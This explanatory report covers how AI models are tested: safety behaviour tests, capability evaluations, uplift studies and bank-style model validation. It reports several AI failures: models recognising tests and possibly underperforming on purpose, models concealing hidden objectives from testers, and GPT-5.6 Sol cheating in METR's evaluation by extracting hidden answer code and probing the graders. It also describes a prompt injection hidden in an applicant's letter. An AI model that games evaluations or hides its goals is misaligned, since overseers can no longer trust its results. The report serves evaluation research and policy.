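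A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises even some of the questions as a test. Suppose the developer's chatbot recognises 90% of the 3,000 questions and answers those safely for that reason. Only the other 300 are evidence of how it treats customers, and 300 clean answers give an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of unsafe answers. If it recognises all 3,000, the test gives no bound, and adding another 3,000 questions of the same kind won't help. Test recognition also weakens Kaur's method of checking a red team against a model that is known to be unsafe. If that model doesn't recognise the test and the real target does, the check will make the red team look better than it is.

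The developer can partly measure whether the model recognises tests by mixing test questions with real customer messages, used with the customers' permission, and asking the model which are which. It could also compare the model's failure rate on the test questions it identified with its rate on those it missed. A low recognition score would be only weak reassurance, because a model might notice a test without reporting it. Replaying real conversations is a partial remedy because they don't have the artificial style of test questions, but few of them contain the rare requests that matter most.

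### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments have begun to ask for evidence that tests of behaviour cannot provide, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives. Their central argument compares two models, one with a hidden objective that it conceals in every test and one with no such objective. Both produce the same test record, so nobody can tell from the record which model the developer has.

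One paper uses the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access to a model that testers need and the access they have. For each law or official guideline it covers, the paper estimates how much access a tester would need to produce the evidence that the rule seems to assume, then compares this with the access that independent testers can usually get. At the lowest level, testers can only send inputs and read outputs. Higher levels let them read the developer's documents and, at the highest, examine the model's internal workings. In all seven of the paper's main examples, at least some of the claims required more access than testers had.

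They think output-behaviour testing is often adequate for narrower claims, such as that a model's bias stays within a limit or that it has a certain ability. For claims that a model has no deception or hidden objectives, they want developers to let outside testers look inside the model as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple program trained to detect a property, such as deception, from the numbers inside the model as it works. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

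Safety regulators never get certainty. They allow aircraft and medical devices onto the market based on tests and probabilities, and arguably they could do the same for AI. Seth and Sankarapu respond that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, while nobody has comparable limits for an advanced AI model. Their response is reasonable when the concern is hidden objectives, but much less persuasive for most of what a regulator asks about a chatbot, such as whether it refuses dangerous biology questions in twenty languages.

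A more serious objection, which the paper calls the strongest, is that looking inside the model might only replace one kind of weak evidence with another. A probe can give consistent results without having found what drives the model's behaviour, and a developer could train a model to produce good probe results. The paper's solution is to require three separate kinds of internal evidence that agree. This would make cheating harder, but nobody has yet shown that it works for outside testers on the largest models, and the paper proposes a voluntary trial, not a legal duty. Even a probe with impressive results can raise far more false alarms than correct ones when deception is rare. If ten answers in a million are deceptive, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of honest answers will raise about 10,000 false alarms.

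Others would avoid the question by restricting what the model can do. If the loan tool can open only one file and a person approves every loan, a hidden objective could do only limited harm. Seth and Sankarapu reply that such controls limit the risk of a particular deployment, while some laws set requirements for the model itself. They are right, but this may be a reason to change those laws.

Seth and Sankarapu's survey of the rules is also weaker than their logical argument. They checked only four of the 21 laws and guidelines against the original text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Deciding how much access a law "implicitly" assumes also takes considerable judgement. A law that requires a company to assess a risk does not necessarily require proof that the risk is absent, and they accept that a company may comply with a law without anyone being able to verify the underlying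 claim.

The invented developer should claim only what its test supports. It can say that this version of the chatbot, with its refusals and filter on, gave no dangerous answers to 3,000 questions. It can also say that, if the questions were independent and the judge reliable, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers to similar questions is 0.1%. It should add how many times it tried each question, how it wrote the questions, which languages they were in, and what it knows about whether the model recognised that it was being tested. It cannot say how much the model knows about viruses, because the safeguards were on.

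## Capability evaluation

The chatbot's 3,000 clean answers don't show how much knowledge about viruses the hypothetical developer's model contains. To find out, the developer needs a capability evaluation, which is designed to find the most the model can do.

### Ability and tendency

A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is how likely the model is to do it in a given setting. A locksmith, for example, can open most of the front doors on his street but is very unlikely to try. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) write in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that capability evaluations focus on "what AI systems can and cannot do", which leaves out what the systems usually do.

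Most test scores reflect both capability and propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which adapts a statistical method for scoring exams to measure propensities, gives the example of a model that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate people. The model is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks, and a tester who saw only its low score might conclude that it lacked the skill. Refusals similarly lower a model's score on a biology test and can hide what it knows. A capability evaluator therefore weakens or removes the refusals, while someone testing a chatbot's behaviour leaves them in place because customers will encounter them.

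A tester cannot work out a model's propensity for unsafe behaviour from its capability, or the reverse. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested this propensity in areas such as cybersecurity, found that it was largely unrelated to general ability. Claude 4 Sonnet, a very capable model for its time, showed a much lower propensity than most of the models that ranked above it in ability.

The same model can therefore pass a behaviour test and fail a capability evaluation, and both results can be correct. Suppose a developer trains a copy of its model not to refuse requests, and the copy solves 64% of a set of laboratory problems on which virologists average 45%. If the developer had agreed to treat expert-level performance as dangerous, the model has reached that threshold, even though the chatbot built on it gave 3,000 answers that broke no rules. The reverse can happen with a small, old model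 that answers every question about growing viruses but gets nearly all of them wrong. It would fail a behaviour test that forbids any attempt to help, but its answers would be of little use to anyone.

### From a threat to a threshold

The evaluator starts with a threat model because it determines most of the later choices. For example, if the attacker has stolen the model's weights, the test has to allow for added software and further training as well as missing safeguards.

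The evaluator then chooses tasks. She can't ask people or models to make a biological weapon, so she picks safer tasks that stand for steps towards one, such as working out why a culture of harmless cells has died. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call these proxy tasks and warn that performance on them does not always predict performance on the real thing. They suggest scoring tasks on features such as complexity, expertise and materials, then checking whether results on one task predict results on similar ones. That would be better than relying on an expert's hunch, but so far the method is only a sketch, and the figures in its worked example are illustrative. The evaluator should also ask which step stops people now, because a model that helps only with the easier steps adds little if people still can't complete the hardest one.

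Next comes elicitation, which usually takes most of the effort:

- **Prompts.** The evaluator rewords the instructions, adds worked examples and lets the model reason for longer before it answers.
- **Tools.** She gives the model whatever the threat model allows, such as a search engine, a place to run code or specialist biology software.
- **Attempts.** She lets the model try each problem several times. A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 20.
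- **Further training.** She trains the model on relevant examples, or gets a "helpful-only" version from the developer, which has no trained refusals.

Scoring a model on the best of 20 attempts makes sense only if the attacker could recognise a success. A hacker can run 20 versions of an attack program and keep the one that works. A novice with 20 laboratory protocols, 19 of them wrong, may be unable to tell which one is right, so the 5% success rate per attempt better describes the novice's chances.

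An evaluator who keeps adjusting her prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that suit only the questions she tested them on. The *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government testing bodies, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets: a handful for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. The evaluator doesn't look at the final set until she has finished tuning.

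A score of 64% means little without a human baseline. The evaluator has to decide whether to compare the model with first-year students or working virologists, how long they get, and whether they may use a search engine. If virologists have to answer from memory in five minutes, they will score so low that almost any model will look dangerous by comparison. The baseline also needs enough people, since the average score of three virologists could be far from the average for the profession.

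Finally, she compares the result with a threshold, the level of ability at which somebody has agreed to act, perhaps by delaying release or guarding the weights more closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes thresholds as early warnings or red lines, and lists developing practical ones as an open research problem. It matters that the threshold is set before the test, because a company with an unwelcome result has a reason to move it. The *Consensus* notes that some companies have revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds. A revision may be justified, since early thresholds were often guesses, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new threshold is better or just more convenient for the company.

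Incidents in 2026 showed that these tests need their own secure environments, because a model with tools, few safeguards and a difficult goal may affect systems outside the test. The network's guide recommends sandboxing any model that can run code, which means confining it to an isolated environment.

### Why the result is a lower bound

If a model solves a test problem without cheating, it has shown that it can solve that problem. If it fails, the evaluators know only that they didn't get a solution with the prompts, tools and time they had. Another team might succeed later with better software. The model might also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, or the company hosting it might have served a compressed copy that performs worse than the original. The result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, and the *Singapore Consensus* concludes that current tests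 cannot rule out a harmful capability.

When a developer reports that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, it may have found that its model performs well on proxy tasks but be unsure whether that would translate into practical help for an attacker. The phrase does not necessarily mean that the developer has found the capability.

The bound holds only if the model succeeded by using the capability being tested. It may instead have seen the questions and answers during training, or found the answer key in the test environment. It will also get about a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Even a valid bound applies only to the tasks in the test, so a model that beats experts on written questions may not be useful for laboratory work.

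An evaluator can get some idea of how far a model's score understates its capability by varying the effort put into elicitation. Suppose the model solves 40% of the problems with a small computing budget, 52% with twice as much, and 64% with four times as much. The score was still rising at the largest budget, so the model can probably do better. If the last doubling had added nothing, she would have more reason to trust the score, at least for that method of elicitation.

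Experts disagree about how much of a capability evaluation an official standard should prescribe. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) argues that standards should name the outcome to evaluate, such as a model's ability to help someone obtain a chemical weapon, and leave the elicitation methods open because rigid methods soon become obsolete. It also recommends giving outside testers enough access to bring out what a model can do, including the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Standards should leave the methods open, but a company that spends an afternoon on elicitation will get a lower score than one that spends a month, and the lower score will look safer. A standard can leave the choice of prompts to the tester and still set a minimum for time, computing power and access.

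### One model and three time horizons

The result can also depend on a scoring rule that few readers would think to ask about. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon to express a model's ability in human terms. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

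METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR produces the figure. It pays professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks it takes an average of the successful times. There are more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR adjusts the model's tools and settings on a small set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in a larger, separate set. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

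probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

For the June evaluation, METR (2026) had access to the final version of Sol and to a "railfree" version, presumably without the usual guardrails. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the launched product's safeguards as "our most robust yet".

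Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same standard set of tools. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, which revealed information about the tests that METR would use to mark its work. The time horizon depended heavily on what METR did with those runs:

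| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

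Each treatment can be defended. Counting cheating as failure shows how much the model did within the rules, but it probably understates the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work, which is wrong if the evaluator wants to know whether Sol can do research. An evaluator worried about hacking might reasonably take more interest in those runs, since breaking into a test environment is some evidence of hacking skill. If a rule required extra precautions for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, then on these point estimates Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method and covered under the other two, even though the runs are the same.

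The episode also shows that capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice. Cheating is a propensity, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often it occurs. Removing the model's refusals would not have solved this problem, because Sol was not refusing the tasks.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This is a sensible way to use weak evidence, but it relies on expert judgement and partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to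 treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Harder tasks can help with part of the problem. The full title of METR's 20 November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the words "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. A high score on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model does work that needs judgement. But people have to mark open-ended tasks, so the results are slower to produce and easier to dispute.

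### Studies of people with and without the model

All of these tests measure what a model does by itself or with an expert's help. The first example in the Executive Order 14110 definition, making weapons substantially easier for non-experts to obtain, concerns what people can do with a model's help. A model can answer virology questions very well and still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience.

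An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't. "Uplift" is the difference the model makes to what they can do. Carro and colleagues exclude these studies from their definition of capability evaluation, and the network's guide lists them separately. A company told to run a "capability evaluation" could therefore reasonably assume that it doesn't need to recruit participants.

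*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study in a physical laboratory, a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

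The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered participants.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, they pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the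 chance of success by about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small to answer its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were much lower. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The observed rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore weak evidence that the models gave no help, but better evidence against a dramatic effect.

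The models were from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only for about the last two weeks. They ran without safety classifiers, but the novices were not expert at using them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Better models or better-trained users could produce a larger effect, and several developers have since reported that they can no longer rule out a high level of biological risk.

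### What an uplift study adds to a quiz

Vaccaro and colleagues define harmful capability uplift as the ability to cause harm that a person gains from a model beyond what existing tools provide. A quiz about viruses tests whether the model's answers are right, but not whether a novice would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow a correct one, or could have found the same answer with a search engine. Red-teaming has a similar gap, because an exercise usually ends when the model produces the forbidden text, without anyone trying to use it.

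They recommend testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. People working alone keep their search engines and other ordinary tools, since taking these away would exaggerate the model's contribution. Testing the model by itself shows whether the person added anything or merely passed on its output. The main result is a ratio:

uplift = performance with the model / performance without it

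A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the ratio for the core sequence was 5.2/6.6, or about 0.8.

The ratio is easy to understand, but it can mislead when successes are rare. If nobody in the control group succeeds and one person with the model does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that result as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a study with ten people in each group, it could easily be luck, because a single success was equally likely to fall in either group if the model made no difference. A regulator also needs the underlying rates, since a rise from 1 to 5 people in 10,000 and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold.

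They also want researchers to worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. They say a study should be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters, and give a fivefold increase as an example. By that standard the laboratory trial is fairly reassuring about mid-2025 models, because the upper limit of its interval for a typical task is a 2.62-fold increase. But the trial doesn't rule out a doubling, which some regulators may consider dangerous. A regulator has to choose the size of effect before the study, and the choice depends partly on how many people she expects to try.

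Earlier studies mostly tested planning on paper, and their results vary. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues reports that in Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4, people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons scored 2.5 times as high with the model as without it. In a study of 15 teams planning attacks, scores with a model were 0.94 times those without one. The laboratory trial, which included Opus 4 among its models, estimated a smaller benefit than Anthropic's test did, but the tasks, people and scoring all differed. A model may well be more useful for writing a plan than for carrying it out.

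Uplift studies are slow and expensive. The trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, by which time developers had released newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using older studies to estimate how uplift rises with scores on cheaper tests, and then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. This would save a lot of time if it worked, but their review lists only nine evaluations, four of which report no ratio, and the laboratory trial suggests that written tests can be a poor guide to practical help. Researchers need many more human studies to fit such a formula with confidence.

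### Evaluating the invented model

The developer worries most about a thief with a year or two of laboratory training and a copy of the weights. Its engineers train the refusals out of a copy of the model and leave out the output filter, since the thief would not have it. Virologists write 300 problems about failed experiments with harmless viruses, and the team sets 75 aside for the final score. Working virologists, with a search engine and half an hour for each problem, solve 45% on average. Before the test, the developer agrees to treat the model as dangerous if it does as well as these virologists.

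The team spends four weeks on the other 225 problems. It tries different prompts, connects the model to biology software and trains it further on published laboratory methods, all inside an isolated network. It then runs the model on the final 75 problems. The model solves 48, or 64%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 74%. Two people read the full record of each success and find no sign that the model copied an answer.

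The model has crossed the threshold, but the chatbot may still be safe to sell if its refusals and filter keep users from reaching the dangerous capability. The risk that one of the thirty employees with access to the weights will copy them is now more urgent. Publishing the weights would give everyone the capability the team measured. If the score had been 30%, the developer could have concluded only that four weeks of this effort did not bring the model up to expert level. A different effort might have succeeded, and the developer would need to test again when better tools appeared.

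The evaluation does not show how much the model would help someone who had never worked in a laboratory. To measure this, the developer could ask two groups of novices to carry out harmless procedures, one with the model and a search engine and the other with only the search engine. The group with the model should use the public chatbot if the concern is misuse by an ordinary customer, and the copy without refusals if the concern is someone who steals the model. A study of the chatbot might find no uplift because the filter blocked the useful answers, and the developer would be wrong to present that result as a finding about the underlying model.

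The 64% also applies to the bank's loan tool, which runs on the same weights, but the figure is of little use to the bank. A capability evaluation on loan files would be more relevant. With enough work on the prompts, a team might get the model to report every missed payment in 500 files. The bank would then know that the model can do this, but its own tool might not, because it uses different instructions and receives badly scanned letters.

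## Model validation

Model validation is the use of evidence to check whether a model is fit for a stated use. The bank, for example, wants to know whether its officers can rely on the loan tool, given the instructions it uses and the scans it receives. "Validation" already has three established meanings, so a company could satisfy one and ignore the other two.

### Held-back data, engineering and banking

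In machine learning, validation usually means checking a model on data that its developers held back from training. Engineers building a model to predict loan defaults might train it on 70% of a bank's past loans, use another 15% (the validation set) to compare versions and choose settings, and save the last 15% for a final test. The chosen version's score on the validation set tends to be too high, because the engineers picked the version that did best on those particular loans. All three portions also come from the same pool, so if the bank has lent only to salaried employees, a good score is little evidence that the model will work for self-employed applicants.

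Engineers in other fields distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. Suppose the bank's specification calls for a summary that lists every late payment from the past two years. A tester verifies the tool by confirming that it does this. The loan officers then discover that they need five years of history to judge an application. The tool meets its specification but fails validation, because the specification was wrong.

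Banks use "model validation" to mean a broad review of a model's design, results and use, usually by people who did not build it. This is the most useful definition for a regulator because it covers who should check the model as well as what they should check.

If a law required the hypothetical developer to "validate its model", the developer could choose what that meant. Its engineers check each training run on data held back from training, so they could truthfully report that they had validated the model hundreds of times, even if nobody had asked what the model was for.

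### What bank regulators mean by it

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, was the main American text on model validation for fifteen years. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

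SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". The definition excludes simple spreadsheet sums and software that only follows fixed rules. The 2011 definition did not require complexity. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, suggests that the agencies narrowed the definition so the guidance would cover fewer systems. A credit score is a quantitative estimate, but the loan tool's one-page summary is not, so the tool would fit the definition poorly even if the agencies had never mentioned generative AI.

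Validation, in SR 26-2, "evaluates whether models perform as expected" and assesses their reliability and limitations. In 2011 the Federal Reserve had described it as work to "verify" that models perform in line with their design objectives and business uses. The banking sense therefore takes in both halves of the engineers' pair. It has three components:

- **Conceptual soundness** is a review of the model's design, assumptions and data, and of the tests its developers ran.
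- **Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened in the real world.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

Throughout, the Federal Reserve wants "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

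### Validating a credit-scoring model

Suppose the bank also has an ordinary credit-scoring model, which estimates the chance that an applicant for a personal loan will default within two years. Its developers fitted it to 60,000 past loans, using each borrower's income, debts and payment history.

The validator starts with conceptual soundness, asking why each variable is in the model and whether its effect runs in a sensible direction. If missed payments lower the estimated risk, for instance, there is probably a mistake in the data. She finds two weaknesses. The developers had results only for loans that the bank granted, so the model may be wrong about the kinds of applicant the bank used to turn away. Nearly all the loans also date from years of low unemployment. The Federal Reserve warned in 2011 that risk estimates can become too optimistic in good times, when the data may not reflect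 harder conditions. The model is still useful, but she records both weaknesses as limits on its use.

For the outcomes analysis she uses back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual results from a period that the developers did not use. She takes 10,000 later loans that are now two years old and sorts them by the model's estimate:

| Estimated chance of default | Loans | Defaults expected | Actual defaults |
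|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 40 | 43 |
| 4% | 4,000 | 160 | 171 |
| 12% | 2,000 | 240 | 338 |

The model puts the groups in the right order, and chance could easily explain the small differences in the first two rows. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference in the third row, because if the loans were independent and the true rate were 12%, the number of defaults would rarely differ from 240 by more than about 30. The bank had decided beforehand to accept errors of up to a fifth in any group, so the model fails for the riskiest applicants. The developers could recalibrate it by raising the 12% estimates to about 17%, or the bank could have a person assess those applicants.

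A year later the bank starts taking applications through a broker, and the share from self-employed people rises from 5% to 30%. The validator cannot back-test the new loans until two years have passed, but the change in applicants is itself a warning. She might recommend smaller loans to this group until she has results. A manager then asks to use the same scores to set credit-card limits, a new use that needs its own analysis. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 sets no schedule, as Sullivan & Cromwell point out.

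A bank with a validation report still lacks effective challenge if the head of lending can ignore the finding about the riskiest applicants. Red-teaming often has the same weakness. SR 11-7 was firmer about independence than its replacement. It generally called for validators to have no stake in the result, and according to Sullivan & Cromwell it suggested tying their pay to the quality of their reviews.

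### Why the method strains on a foundation model

The Federal Reserve excludes generative and agentic AI (models that produce text or images, and systems that take actions for their users) from SR 26-2, describing them in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving". It tells banks to rely on their general risk management to choose controls for them. It does not explain in the footnote where validation would fail, but the developer's language model creates problems for all three components.

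Conceptual soundness is difficult to assess for the language model because there is no theory behind its design for a validator to inspect. Training set its billions of parameters automatically, so nobody can give a reason for each one, as the person who chose the variables in the credit-scoring model can. The validator can still examine the training data and the developer's main decisions. Where theory is impractical, the Federal Reserve also accepts substitutes such as interpretability measures, which help to show what drives a model's output, or comparison with other models. These are useful, though two language models trained on similar text may agree because they share a mistake.

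For rare catastrophes, there are no outcomes to analyse. A bank can compare its forecasts with hundreds of defaults a year, but there is no such record of epidemics started with a chatbot's help, and a regulator cannot wait for one. Capability evaluations and refusal tests supply some evidence, but they measure proxies for the harm.

SR 11-7 had sensible advice for banks that lacked the data to validate a model properly: pay more attention to its limitations, make sure senior managers know about them, and consider restricting its use. The invented developer could follow this advice, since its model runs on its own servers, but a company that publishes its model's weights could not, because it gives up control over how people use them.

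Monitoring compares a model's performance with an expectation, but a model with many uses has no single expectation to meet. One update might improve its loan summaries and worsen its answers to chemistry questions. Apollo Research recommended shifting from evaluating AI systems designed for specific uses to evaluating the range of their capabilities. This makes sense when looking for dangerous abilities that nobody planned, but validation can't begin until someone specifies a use.

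Another reason for lawmakers not to copy SR 26-2 into a duty on foundation models is that it is not binding, even for credit scores. The Federal Reserve states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, although regulators can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A law that required "validation in accordance with SR 26-2" would make optional guidance mandatory and apply it to models it excludes.

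### Whether red-teaming can be part of validation

When NIST asked for comments in 2023, its list of techniques included "Model validation and verification, including AI red-teaming". The only defensible reading of this phrase is that a red team's findings are part of the evidence for validation, although it could also be read to mean that red-teaming a model is enough to validate it.

A red team can show that a system is unfit for a use. Suppose the bank requires that nothing an applicant writes can remove a missed payment from the summary. The tester who hid a line of white text in a letter showed that the tool did not meet this requirement, and good results on thousands of files from honest applicants would not change that. If all her attacks had failed, she would have had some evidence about dishonest applicants but none about badly scanned letters, unfair summaries or officers who never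 open the file, which validation also has to cover.

Red-teaming can also contribute to verification. If the specification limits the tool to the file it is summarising, a tester who tries to open another customer's file is checking whether the tool meets the specification. Some red-teaming is neither verification nor validation. A team that searches a newly trained model for any dangerous ability cannot validate the model, because it has no stated use to assess the model against.

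The older, military kind of red-teaming is closer to validation than most red-teaming done with prompts. Officers learned to question their own side's plans, which is much of what bank regulators now call effective challenge. A red team with the same task would ask whether the bank should use a language model on loan files at all, as a validator would when reviewing conceptual soundness.

### Fixing the use

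Despite these difficulties, a bank, hospital or regulator does not need to validate a foundation model for everything. It can choose one use and validate the system for that. The developer's output filter is a good candidate because its only purpose is to block dangerous biology. Specialists can label thousands of answers as dangerous or harmless, and a validator can count how many of each the filter blocks in every language the chatbot supports. This would validate only the filter, not the model behind it.

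In June 2026 CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the regulators were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management, to assess banks' AI. In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with the generative and agentic AI that SR 26-2 excludes. The framework's first component is a defined purpose and permitted use. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

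The framework creates no new duties for banks, but its examples show that a model's risk tier depends on how it is used. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that AI-assisted underwriting falls in the second-highest of four risk tiers and real-time credit decisions in the highest. The loan tool would probably belong in the second-highest tier, because it informs a person who makes the decision. If the bank let the tool approve loans by itself, the tool would move up a tier even though the model had not changed.

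The bank writes down the tool's use, which is to summarise personal-loan applications in English for an officer who makes the decision. It sets three requirements before looking at any results. The tool must omit missed payments in fewer than 2% of files, which is the rate at which officers omit them when writing their own summaries. Its summaries must not be harsher on applicants with foreign names, and nothing in an applicant's letter may change its account of missed payments.

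The developer will not share its training data or the model's weights. The Federal Reserve recognises that vendors may withhold these, but still expects a bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance as well as the bank can. The validator reads the developer's documentation and concentrates on what the bank can see, including the tool's instructions, the software that turns scans into text, and the files the tool can open.

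Outcomes are easier to find than for viruses, because the bank's account records show which payments were late. The tool omitted a late payment in 0.6% of the 2,000 test files, well below the officers' rate. It fails the other two requirements, because in earlier tests it wrote harsher summaries for matched files with foreign names, and the red team changed a summary by adding a sentence to a letter. The bank removes names before the files reach the model, although letters may contain other clues to where someone comes from. It also places a list of missed payments, taken directly from the account records, beside every summary.

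The validator then tests the officers. Without showing them the new list, she gives them 200 practice files in which the summary leaves out a missed payment. They notice in only 30, so the review that the bank had been counting on as a safeguard catches 15% of omissions. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) similarly warns banks that naming a human reviewer may not amount to meaningful oversight. The validator repeats the exercise with the list on the screen and reruns the fairness and letter tests before she approves the tool for this use.

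Her approval can quickly become out of date. According to Steptoe, under the OCC's framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes with updates and prompts. The bank therefore reruns a sample of files every month, and repeats the whole validation whenever it rewrites the instructions or the developer replaces the model. Its contract needs to require the developer to give notice of a replacement, so that the bank knows when to revalidate.

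## How current laws and guidance word their testing duties

The bank could set clear requirements for its loan tool because it knew what the tool was for. Lawmakers writing about general-purpose models have no single use in mind, and most use broad verbs such as "evaluate" and "assess". These verbs leave more to the developer when the rest of the text doesn't answer the six questions that distinguish one kind of test from another. A company also needs to know who does the testing, when, and what happens after a bad result.

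### NIST's two drafts

NIST's voluntary guidance on misuse comes closer than any of the laws below to distinguishing the kinds of test, but it is still a draft. NIST published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July 2024. It released a second draft under the same title (2025) on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the order that had called for the guidance. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version.

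NIST's second draft recommends two kinds of test before a developer deploys a model. Practice 4.1 is to "evaluate model capabilities on tasks relevant to assessing misuse risk". Practice 4.2 is to use red-teaming to "assess whether threat actors could bypass model or system safeguards designed to prevent misuse". A company that only red-teamed its chatbot would have followed Practice 4.2 but not 4.1.

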